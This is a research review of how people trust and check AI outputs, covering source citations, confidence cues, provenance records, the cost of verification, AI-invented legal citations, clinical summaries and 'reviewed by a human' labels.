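In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing sources that people can't open. Each of 5,151 US adults who used AI at least monthly saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The answer was about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug, and was either right or wrong. The wrong answer about the drug recommended a starting dose five times too high. Some screenshots showed source icons, some showed how confident the chatbot was, some combined icons with confident or cautious wording, and some showed none of these.

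The indicators had only small effects. Source icons led to slightly more trust than a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than no indicator.

Participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, they rated the accuracy of right answers 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers 3.63. Some participants saw signs of high confidence and others saw signs of low confidence, regardless of whether the answer was right. Those shown high confidence rated accuracy 3.77, and those shown low confidence rated it 3.62. The signs therefore influenced ratings about as much as correctness did, even though they gave no information about whether an answer was right.

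Participants were more sceptical of medical answers, but this did not make them better at spotting the wrong dose. Those who saw a sign of confidence rated medical answers as less accurate than the others, but the gap between their ratings of right and wrong answers was not measurably larger for medical ones. They seem to have been more suspicious of medical answers in general, whether right or wrong.

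Once the researchers told participants whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between indicators disappeared. When participants had seen a sign of confidence, trust rose by about half a point for right answers and fell by 1.4 points for wrong ones.

Indicators still matter. People no longer need clues about an answer once they know it is wrong, but reviewers have to act on their first impression, before they know. Overconfident signals can also do lasting damage, because people lost more trust in a chatbot when it had sounded sure and turned out to be wrong.

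Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, which would give the reader less reason to check it.

### Incomplete records and true content

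Provenance can also make people trust something less, even when it is true. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023) showed 595 social media users in the US and UK a mock Twitter feed with nine photographs and videos. Participants rated each item first without provenance, then again with an icon that opened a history of who had made and edited the file.

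The history followed C2PA, a standard for attaching signed records to media files. Under this standard, a record is incomplete if someone edited the file without updating the record, for example because their software did not support C2PA. A record is invalid if someone deliberately tampered with it. The researchers did not explain these terms to participants, because social media companies seldom explain theirs. The table shows how trust changed on a five-point scale in feeds that contained all three kinds of record.

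| State of the record | Claim about the item was true | Claim about the item was false |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | +0.19 | −0.15 |
| Incomplete | −0.53 | −0.66 |
| Invalid | −1.14 | −0.68 |

Complete provenance records slightly helped people distinguish true claims from false ones, raising trust in the true claims and lowering it in the false ones. Incomplete records lowered trust in both by similar amounts. Invalid records lowered trust more in true claims than in false ones, but people may have trusted the false claims less from the start, which would leave less room for trust to fall.

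Some suspicion is justified when someone has tampered with a record, but an incomplete record may mean only that a photographer used older software. In a plain-language summary of the study, Feng (2023) describes the confusion as a blurred line between whether the record is credible and whether the content is.

Everyone rated the same items twice, so some of the changes could have come from seeing the items again. Comparing different participants avoids this problem and gives stronger evidence, though only for a single truthful news article. People who saw it with an incomplete record lost about half a point more trust than people who saw it with a complete one.

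The same confusion could cause under-reliance in a hospital. Suppose an AI summary lists a patient's bad reaction to an antibiotic, based on a record from another clinic that doesn't name its author. The missing name is a reason to ask the patient about the reaction. A doctor who instead dismisses the warning may prescribe the antibiotic to someone who does react badly to it.

### How far the results apply to professionals

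The figures from these experiments may not apply in a hospital or law firm. Kim's team chose questions that most people could not answer, whereas a doctor can often recognise a wrong answer without opening a source. Professionals are also responsible for the outcome, use the same tool many times and may have less time per case. It is hard to say whether they would check more or fewer than 10% of citations.

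The way people respond to citations may apply to other settings better than the experiment's exact numbers do. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians were more likely to defer to the AI when they judged that a citation supported its answer, even when the AI was wrong. The evidence is limited because the AI wrongly contradicted a physician's correct first answer only 48 times, and only 23 of those recommendations came with a citation that seemed to support them. The physicians may also have judged a citation more generously because they already found the answer convincing.

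Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment to settle this. Researchers would show physicians right and wrong recommendations, each with a source that supports the answer, a source that only covers the same topic, a source that contradicts the answer, or no source. If physicians accepted more wrong advice with a source on the same topic than with no source, the citation itself would be increasing over-reliance.

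Li and Aral found that links had less effect on people with a college degree. This doesn't necessarily mean that professionals are harder to sway, because a degree isn't the same as knowledge of the subject. An experienced lawyer reading about an unfamiliar area of law may be closer to Kim's participants than to an expert in that area.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, concludes that clinicians' trust consistently predicted whether they accepted AI recommendations, and that clinicians often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. These findings suggest that a display that only raises trust will lead clinicians to accept more of both. However, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, notes that clinicians' reliance on AI can change even when their reported confidence does not.

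The experiments with lay people did not test the provenance that would help the anaesthetist most, the date of the patient record behind a summary. A date may work better than a citation because the reader can see it without opening anything. But doctors might also overreact to it, as with incomplete media records, and treat everything in a two-week-old record as wrong. An experiment could test both possibilities by giving clinicians accurate and outdated summaries, with and without the date, and counting how many of each they accepted.

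## Why reviewers seldom check sources, and when checking pays

A doctor can read the date on a patient record at a glance, but most provenance helps only people who spend time checking it, and few do. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants looked at the web address behind a citation for only about 10% of the answers that had citations. They may have been careless, or skipping the check may be sensible when most answers are right and checking is slow.

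### Checking as a choice about effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is largely a choice. Drawing on behavioural economics, they assume that checking an answer takes effort and accepting it takes almost none. They also assume that people weigh this effort against the expected benefit, often without noticing, and pick the option that seems best. If so, people will accept fewer wrong answers when checking gets easier or when being right matters more to them.

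The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, after seeing a suggestion from a simulated AI that was usually right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

When the route wasn't shown, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on easy ones. Highlighting the route made no measurable difference on easy or medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the hardest ones, where solving the maze alone took far more work than following a line. Writing the route out ("left, up, right, up") helped less than highlighting it.

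A simpler explanation for these results is that people may have noticed the error without weighing anything, because a line crossing a wall is easy to spot. The study with 114 participants is a better test because it varied the bonus for a right answer. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher, which suggests they chose to try harder. In another study, participants could give up part of their pay to see the route, and they gave up about 17 more credits out of 100 on medium mazes than on easy ones.

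The main objection to the account is that it is hard to prove wrong, because it depends on how people perceive the effort and benefits involved. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected the highlighted route to help on medium mazes too. When it didn't, they could still say that it had saved too little effort. Perceptions can also be mistaken. A reviewer who thinks the AI rarely errs will see little point in checking, even if it errs often. The participants had practised on mazes where they learned whether each answer was right, but many reviewers never find out. Vasconcelos and colleagues caution that their task was a low-stakes game and that the results may not carry over to open-ended work.

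### Explanations that let people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The paper's standard for success is that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. To meet it, the person needs a way to catch the AI's errors in individual answers. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, for example by highlighting the words that influenced it most. An AI can reach a wrong answer for plausible reasons, so such a description seldom shows whether the answer is right.

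A reviewer can use a highlighted route through a maze to check an AI's answer, because following a route is much quicker than finding one. A passage from a trusted encyclopaedia is enough to confirm where Einstein was born. But highlighted phrases in a film review don't show whether the review is favourable overall, because the rest of it might change the reader's verdict.

Some checks can confirm a claim but can't refute it. A valid route proves that a maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none. Similarly, a passage from a reliable source can confirm a sentence, but if the citation is irrelevant, the reviewer has to research the question from scratch. Comparisons need more evidence. Fok and Weld expect that someone asked which of three exits is nearest would need to see the shortest route to each. Likewise, if a doctor reads that one drug is the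 best choice and the citation is to a trial against placebo, the trial gives no evidence about the alternatives.

Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In all five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence.

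That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already published, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. Written rationales appear in both groups. The five successes also came from mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks, so the kind of task may explain them just as well as the kind of explanation does. Requiring the person and the AI together to outperform either one alone is also a demanding standard. A hospital that has to keep a doctor in charge may value an explanation that makes the doctor more accurate, even if the AI alone would do better.

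Fok and Weld, like Guo and colleagues, would judge reliance by what a person could have known at the time. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time, accepting the AI's answer is a good decision, even if that answer turns out to be wrong. By that standard, it is not always a mistake for a reviewer to leave a source unopened.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model shows when it is. Checking pays when:

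chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × loss avoided > cost of the check

Suppose 5% of an AI's outputs are wrong, a check catches 60% of the wrong ones, and each error that gets through takes 300 minutes to fix. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.60 × 300 = 9 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes five minutes but not if it takes fifteen. The table shows how the result changes when one figure is varied at a time.

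| Situation | Most time a check is worth |
|---|---|
| Starting case | 9 minutes |
| The check catches 90% of errors | 13.5 minutes |
| The check catches 30% of errors | 4.5 minutes |
| Only 1% of outputs are wrong | 1.8 minutes |
| The reviewer bears a tenth of the loss | 0.9 minutes to the reviewer |

Provenance can make a check faster. If a reviewer needs 12 minutes to find the passage behind a statement, the check isn't worth making, but it is if a link cuts the time to three minutes. Provenance can also change the share of errors the reviewer catches. A visible record date may raise it by prompting the reviewer to look for newer entries. A link to an old passage that supports the statement may lower it if the reviewer reads that passage and stops there.

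The last row shows why a reviewer may check too little even with accurate beliefs about the AI. If an error takes up 300 minutes of a client's time but only 30 of the reviewer's, the reviewer has no selfish reason to spend more than 54 seconds on a check. Checks that take between 54 seconds and nine minutes are worthwhile for the group as a whole but not for the reviewer. The reviewer has even less reason to check if the employer counts finished cases and ignores errors.

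The formula leaves out the harm done when a check leads someone to reject a correct output. If that happens with 2% of correct outputs and each rejection wastes 60 minutes, the average loss is 0.95 × 0.02 × 60 ≈ 1.1 minutes per check. The starting check would then be worth about 7.9 minutes.

Checking only some outputs often saves more time than checking them all. Suppose 20 of 100 outputs show warning signs, and those 20 contain four of the five errors. Checking all 100 for five minutes each would take 500 minutes and avoid 900 minutes of losses, saving a net 400 minutes. Checking only the 20 would take 100 minutes and avoid 720 minutes of losses, saving a net 620.

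Reviewers may not have time for even a worthwhile check. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimates that verifying each citation by hand in PubMed, a database of medical papers, would take about 70 minutes, while a consultation lasts 15.

### Lower trust with no more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested whether experts would work differently with PaperTrail, the team's tool for checking an AI's answer against research papers claim by claim. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited two AI drafts of roughly 300 words about Mars exploration. One draft compared four papers, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. Each participant edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with ordinary citations that opened the source text.

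| Average result | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

The differences in trust and usability were statistically significant, but those in reliance and confidence were not. With ordinary citations, people who trusted the AI more changed less of its text (a correlation of 0.57). With PaperTrail, trust and the amount of text changed were almost unrelated (0.06).

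Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest three reasons why lower trust didn't lead to more editing. Learning a new interface may have taken attention from the draft. Participants may have trusted the AI less but counted on PaperTrail to warn them of serious problems. Finally, the tool may have made some people more trusting and others less, so that the effects cancelled out. Over half the participants also mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes, and one said it had made them depend on the AI more and check less.

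The cost-benefit account fits these comments. PaperTrail gave participants more to read, and they had little to gain from a better draft because they were unpaid volunteers working on other people's papers. But the drop in trust may partly reflect annoyance with a tool that many found cluttered and slow. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 participants, some for rushing through without using the tools, so the results leave out some of the people most likely to accept a draft unread.

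The measure of reliance has its own problems. It is based on edit distance, the number of words a person would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another:

Reliance = 1 − (word edits ÷ number of words in the longer text)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the". A score of 1 means the person changed none of the counted words, and 0.75 means the edits amount to a quarter of them. Suppose a draft has 150 counted words and one dangerously wrong number. Someone who corrects only the number scores 0.993, which looks like almost total reliance, while someone who polishes the style and misses the number might score 0.6. A person who checks every claim, finds them all correct and leaves the text alone scores 1.

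Nobody assessed the quality of the edited texts, so the study can't show whether PaperTrail helped people remove more errors. People using it did not change measurably more words, but with 26 participants the study could have missed a moderate difference.

### Signs of doubt and evidence beside the answer

People may check sources more often when an answer begins by expressing uncertainty. Sohn, Hong and Park (2025), in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, gave six people quiz questions with a chatbot's answers and a button that opened the source. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure" and 30% of the others. After opening a source, they accepted 58% of answers when it was relevant and 16% when it was unrelated.

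The direction of the effect is plausible, but six people are far too few for precise figures. The published percentages are also odd when combined. They imply that participants who didn't open the source accepted nearly every answer with an unrelated source but only about 62% of those with a relevant one, even though they should have had no way to tell which sources were relevant.

More checking also didn't necessarily lead to better decisions. Half the chatbot's answers were wrong, and the researchers balanced right and wrong answers across the conditions, so neither expressed doubt nor an irrelevant source indicated an error. When an AI expresses doubt at random, people spend time on right answers as well as wrong ones. To save time, as in the example with 20 suspicious outputs, the AI would have to express doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong.

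Another option is to put the evidence where people can see it without clicking. In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 560 US adults each rated the accuracy of nine AI answers on a five-point scale. One group saw only the answers, another saw three Google results beside each answer, and a third group had to run a search. About nine in ten results contained a correct answer.

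| Average accuracy rating | Answer only | Results shown | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Answers with a minor falsehood | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Answers with a major falsehood | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Seeing search results made people more doubtful of false answers without making them doubt true ones. Searching for themselves also made them more confident in true answers. The comparison shows that evidence can improve people's judgement once they have it, but it doesn't show that they would search without being required to. Nahar and colleagues also found that both groups with search results thought less of the AI overall, so customers may like a product less if the company makes it easier to check.

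### Lawyers and invented cases

Lawyers can easily check whether a cited case exists, yet some still file citations to cases that AI invented. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions that address AI-generated falsehoods, mostly where a court found or implied that someone had relied on them. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people without a lawyer, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, as Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

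The number of cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third, and reports that Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as late cases are added to the database. The database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), but Robert's figures now imply about 944 from before 2026. The counts for recent quarters may grow in the same way.

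The database can't show how often lawyers check their citations, because those who catch an invented case before filing never appear in it. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. But the cases show that some lawyers skip an easy check despite a serious risk to themselves. Penalties in April and May 2026 included fines of $1,000 and, in one Alabama case, a $17,200 fine, a filing ban and a referral to the bar.

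The lawyers may have misjudged the chance of an error. Suppose looking up every citation in a brief takes 30 minutes and catches every invented case, and a sanction would be as bad for the lawyer as losing 3,000 minutes. Checking is worthwhile if the chance of being sanctioned without it is above 1%. A lawyer who thinks the software can't invent cases will put that chance near zero.

Specialist legal software may encourage that belief because it retrieves real documents. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools, and Charlotin lists cases in which lawyers had used LexisNexis products or the legal assistant CoCounsel. Newer versions may make fewer errors.

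Deadlines can also leave reviewers little time to check sources. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which three lawyers broke professional rules over a brief that cited invented authorities. The judge fined two of them but not the third, the local counsel, who had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors.

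Looking up a case catches only the crudest mistake, citing a case that doesn't exist. Hicks points out that someone has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument, and use a citator, a service that tracks later decisions, to check whether another court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the dispute can spot a harmful concession. If better software mainly eliminates invented cases, errors will be rarer, but those that remain will take longer to find.

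### Clinicians and linked records

There is less evidence about clinicians who check AI summaries against patient records. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* reports a pilot in which physicians reviewed the records of patients with heart failure. Those who relied on AI summaries with links to the original documents often finished faster, with no loss of accuracy. The summaries may have saved more time than the links did, and a small pilot could easily miss rare but serious errors.

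Clinicians also liked an interface that let them click any sentence in a summary to see its source, according to *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*. That was an early usability test, and clinicians on a busy ward may not open the link, or may miss an error when they do.

*CARE* (2026) measured corrections directly by having three clinicians edit AI summaries with and without a tool that flagged possible problems. With the tool, they removed or rewrote 56% of the sentences containing invented information. They spent about eight seconds on each sentence of the original record, with or without the tool. The clinicians also co-wrote the paper and worked on test material, so doctors with real patients may do better or worse.

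Links help least with information that a summary leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* found that missing information was the main problem with an AI chart review tool in one health system, and warns that missing information is harder to detect than invented information. To find an omission, a reviewer may have to read the whole record and lose most of the time the summary saved.

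*Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* describes a rehabilitation clinician who received a well-written AI discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the new medicines but did not explain an unusual combination of painkillers or an anticonvulsant dose, or mention whether the patient had had a seizure. Links to the medication record would have confirmed the list, but to decide whether to continue the drugs, the clinician still needed to know why the other hospital had prescribed them.

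## What a "reviewed by a human" label does

A reviewer with no time to open the sources may look for a sign that somebody else has already checked them. Some organisations provide a review label, a notice that a human has checked an AI output. The label is quick to read, but it doesn't show what the check involved, and it may lead the next reviewer to check less.

### What the label can mean

Suppose the AI summary that the anaesthetist reads before the knee operation is labelled "Reviewed by a nurse". The nurse could have done any of four things.

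| Meaning | What the nurse did | What the anaesthetist can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Saw it | Read the summary through | Nothing in it looked odd to the nurse |
| Compared it with the sources | Checked the medicines against the medication list | The summary matched the list on that day |
| Corrected it | Changed a dose that the AI had copied wrongly | The draft had at least one error, which is now gone |
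| Took responsibility for it | Signed the summary | Someone will answer for it |

Signing, checking and correcting a text do not always go together. A consultant can sign a summary without reading it. A clerk who has no authority to sign can still compare every line with the record. Someone who corrects a spelling mistake may not have checked any of the facts.

Even a careful comparison might not have protected this patient, because the cardiologist prescribed the blood thinner on 10 March. A nurse who compared the summary with the medication list on 4 March would have found that they matched, and would have found the error only by comparing them again after the new prescription was on the list, for example on 12 March.

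A more useful record would give the reviewer's name and expertise, the date, and what the reviewer checked and changed. With the name left out, it might read: "Ward nurse, 4 March. Compared medicines and allergies with the record of 3 March. Corrected one dose. Did not check the anaesthetic guidance." The anaesthetist can see that the nurse checked the medicines 13 days ago and did not judge whether the guidance allows a spinal anaesthetic. Software can fill in the name, date and changes, but only the nurse knows what the check covered.

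A "no changes" entry is hard to interpret, because either the output was correct or the reviewer did not look closely. A longer history of the reviewer's decisions helps distinguish the two. If one nurse has approved 400 summaries without changing any, while colleagues correct one in ten similar ones, the nurse probably isn't reading them properly.

### Labels that mention only AI

Much of the research on disclosure tested notices that mentioned AI involvement but not human review. These notices usually lower trust, though often not by much.

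Long, Oyewole and colleagues, in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, showed 1,500 US adults four real public health messages from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). As far as the researchers knew, the messages had nothing to do with AI, so any difference in ratings could be attributed to the label. A notice that AI had generated or edited a message lowered its credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Messages labeled "edited" were rated no more credible than those labeled "generated", although editing implies that a person wrote the original.

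People also learned less from messages with an AI label. Their odds of answering a question correctly were 17% lower. Participants got 79% of the questions right on average, and a 17% fall in the odds from that level would bring them to about 76%. Long and colleagues describe the result as 17% less information, which makes the loss sound larger than it was.

Concealing the use of AI carried a bigger risk. Some participants saw the messages without a label and then read that the CDC had used AI for messages like these and decided not to say so. They rated the CDC's trustworthiness half a point lower than people who had seen the label from the start.

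Patients react to AI labels in much the same way. Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, asked 1,455 members of a hospital system's advisory panel to rate replies to patients' messages, some written by doctors and others by GPT-3.5. Regardless of who wrote the reply, the researchers attached a notice naming either an AI or a human author, or no notice. Respondents preferred the AI's replies by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, but they were 0.13 points less satisfied when the notice named AI than when it named a human. The survey dates from late 2023, and patients may have become used to such messages since then.

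The same pattern appears in news. *Feeling iffy about generative AI*, an experiment with 683 people, found that every kind of AI disclosure it tested made news seem less trustworthy, although the effect depended on readers' political position and other characteristics. UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* describes 2022 research in which people believed news less when they thought AI had written it.

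An "AI-generated" label may reduce trust because readers take it to mean that nobody supervised the machine. Long and colleagues cite a study by Altay and Gilardi in which most people made that assumption. When the researchers explained that AI had only helped with drafting or clarity, the label's negative effect disappeared. If that explanation is right, saying that a human checked the output should restore some of the lost trust.

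### Statements that a human checked the output

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people trusted a person or organisation less after it disclosed using AI, even when the disclosure said that a human had reviewed the AI's output. Other gentle wordings did not prevent the fall either. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes their 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20%. *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, a later paper by the same researchers, attributes the fall to doubts about legitimacy, because using AI departs from the expectation that a person does the work.

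Trust was lower when a review statement accompanied the AI disclosure than when AI wasn't mentioned, so the statement did not fully offset the loss of trust from the disclosure. It may still have reduced that loss. Testing this requires comparing an AI label that includes a review statement with the same label without one. That comparison is also more relevant to professional reviewers, who usually already know that the output came from an AI.

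Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* describes an experiment that came close to this. The organisation, which trains journalists, recruited 3,995 people with Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota. Some participants saw a story with no label or with a label that no AI had been involved. Others saw one of four AI labels:

- AI was used
- AI was used, and how
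- AI was used, how, and that a human reviewed the result
- AI was used, how, that a human reviewed the result, and why the newsroom used AI

Confidence in the news organisation rose as the AI labels became more detailed, but it was highest with no label or with the label saying AI was not used. Trusting News does not give a separate figure for the effect of mentioning human review, so the explanations of how and why the newsroom used AI may account for much of the rise.

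People who knew a lot about how journalism works lost the most confidence when they saw an AI label, and the more detailed labels restored some of it. Those who knew less hardly reacted. Professionals who read AI outputs in their own field may react like the knowledgeable group, since they understand what can go wrong and what a check involves, but the experiment did not test that.

Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, tested a review statement separately from other information. They had 340 US patients compare labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that uses AI to detect an irregular heartbeat. Every label described an AI device, but only some stated that the patient's own health care provider had verified its results. This statement was one of four pieces of information that each made patients 14% to 19% more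 likely to trust the device. The others were regulatory approval, high accuracy and the benefit over usual care.

An experiment on news seems to contradict this. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) gave people articles with no label, a one-line AI label, or a detailed label that described what the AI had done, said a human had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors. They analyzed data from 34 people.

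| Average result | No label | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (3 to 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (3 to 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Share of articles whose source people checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The review statement may not have caused the lower trust, because it always came with a longer account of the AI's work, such as drafting substantial parts of the article. Everyone also read the unlabelled articles first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the differences. Yet 22 of the 34 said they preferred the detailed label, and some missed the assurance of human approval when they saw the one-line version. People may want to know about a human review even if the label that mentions it makes them trust the article less.

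The rise in source-checking suggests that a review statement doesn't always make people less careful. But participants mostly said they checked because they were curious about the topic, and checking showed them only the original article's headline and its publisher's logo. We can infer little from this about how a doctor would check a colleague's work.

Labels can also go unnoticed. Prajod and colleagues excluded six of their original 40 participants because they overlooked or did not read a label, despite instructions to read it. In a second experiment by Trusting News, only 44% of people noticed a label that appeared on hover, compared with more than 80% for labels in the sidebar or below the article. Hiding review details behind an icon saves space, but many readers will miss them.

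A review statement probably makes people trust an output more if they already know that AI produced it. None of these experiments measured whether the extra trust was deserved. Zhu's smartwatch app did not exist, so no provider had verified anything, but the statement still raised trust. Patients cannot tell a thorough check from a careless one if the same sentence describes both, so their trust does not show how many errors they would accept. The researchers also did not test professionals who had to approve or reject the output.

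### Checking after someone else has checked

Social loafing is the tendency to put less effort into a task as part of a team than alone. It could affect anyone who checks an output that a colleague or a machine has already checked.

In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek et al., 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and the others received pictures of boards that an industrial robot had supposedly already inspected, with red marks around the defects it found. The robot marked every defect in the first 240 pictures but missed five of the 24 defects in the last 80. Students who worked after the robot found 3.3 of those five on average, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

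The pictures were blurred except in a small window that the students moved with the mouse, so the researchers knew where each student had looked and for how long. The two groups searched about the same area, took about the same time, and reported similar effort and responsibility. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot searched the same way but paid less attention. If so, a log showing that a doctor opened every page and spent five minutes on a summary is weak evidence that the doctor would have noticed an error.

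The evidence is not strong. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only for an effect in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.07. The effect could also have a cause other than loafing. Students working alone had found defects throughout, but those working after the robot had seen 240 pictures in a row without an unmarked defect. People who rarely find anything may stop expecting to. A reviewer who follows a good colleague is in the same position, so the practical problem is similar whichever explanation is right.

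In an earlier experiment by Cymek and Manzey (2022), which Cymek and colleagues summarise, two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the first person made almost no errors, the second gradually checked less often and missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

A second person does not always make less effort. Cymek and colleagues also describe a study in which people filled gift bags with cotton balls and performed equally well alone, alongside another person, or alongside a robot. On simple, well-practised tasks, people can even try harder when others are present. Loafing is more likely when nobody can identify or evaluate each person's contribution, when people expect a colleague to do well, or when their own work seems redundant.

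A bare review label encourages two of these beliefs, that a colleague has done the job well and that another check would add little. A fuller record should do less harm. If the anaesthetist reads that the nurse did not check the guidance, the anaesthetist knows that checking it would not repeat the nurse's work. If the record will also show what the anaesthetist checked, others will be able to see the anaesthetist's contribution.

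*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) tested whether two people working side by side catch more automation errors than one. Students monitored a simulated flight task alone or in pairs. The pairs were as likely as individuals to miss events that the automation did not flag, and as likely to follow its wrong directions. A follow-up, *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (2001), found that the bias persisted among professional aircrews. Both members of a crew watch the same displays, so an error that misleads one can easily mislead the other.

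There seems to be no published experiment in which professionals judged the same AI outputs with and without a notice that a colleague had checked them. The students who inspected circuit boards followed a robot whose work they could see, and the aircrews worked together rather than one after another. The Greek teachers learned that a suggested mark came from an AI or from a colleague, but never that a colleague had approved an AI's mark. A useful experiment would give professionals a mix of right and wrong outputs with no label, a label saying only that a human had reviewed them, or a record of what the first reviewer checked. It would then count how many right and wrong outputs they accepted in each case.

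### How a first review can leave more errors

Suppose 10 of 100 AI outputs are wrong and a reader working alone catches half of them, leaving five. The organisation then adds a first reviewer, who catches 20% of the errors, and labels every output as reviewed. Eight errors reach the reader. If the reader still caught half, only four would remain. But if the label makes the reader less careful, so that the reader also catches only 20%, the number left is:

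10 × (1 − 0.20) × (1 − 0.20) = 6.4

More errors get through with two people checking than with one. The table varies the assumptions.

| First reviewer catches | Reader catches | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| No first reviewer | 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 50% | 4 |
| 20% | 37.5% | 5 |
| 20% | 20% | 6.4 |
| 60% | 20% | 3.2 |

A weak first review helps only if the reader stays fairly alert, in this case catching more than 37.5% of the remaining errors. If the first reviewer catches at least half the errors, no more than five reach the reader, so the result can't be worse than before. The circuit boards are an extreme case of a strong first review. The robot missed five of 96 defects, and the students after it found 3.3 of those, leaving 1.7, assuming they kept the robot's correct marks. Students working alone found about 80% of all the defects and missed about 19, so the combination was still far better,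 even though the robot made the students less alert.

The calculation assumes that the two people catch errors independently, so that the reader is as likely to notice an error the first reviewer missed as any other. That is optimistic when both have seen the AI's answer. A fluent, plausible mistake can anchor both of them, while both will notice an absurd one. Suppose five of the ten errors are obvious and five are plausible, and each person catches 40% of the obvious ones and none of the plausible ones. Each still catches 20% overall, but the number left is:

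(5 × 0.6 × 0.6) + 5 = 6.8

In the worst case, the reader would notice only the errors that the first reviewer has already removed, and eight would remain.

A label that makes readers less suspicious could also reduce under-reliance. Suppose the reader working alone wrongly rejects nine of the 90 right outputs, but only three when they carry the label, and the first reviewer doesn't make any right output wrong. Total mistakes then fall from 14 (5 wrong outputs accepted and 9 right ones rejected) to 9.4 (6.4 accepted and 3 rejected). But if accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the weighted total rises from 59 to 67. The same label could therefore be useful for sorting routine letters but harmful for prescribing.

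### When a review removes the need for a label

Some laws require an AI label but waive it if a human has reviewed the output. Under Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that publishes text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose if AI generated or manipulated it. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The rule has applied since 2 August 2026.

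The exemption requires both a review process and someone who takes responsibility for the result. An editor who takes responsibility for unchecked AI text would not qualify, nor would an anonymous reader who checks the text for a website with no responsible publisher. But the article does not specify how thorough the review must be or require anyone to compare the text with its sources.

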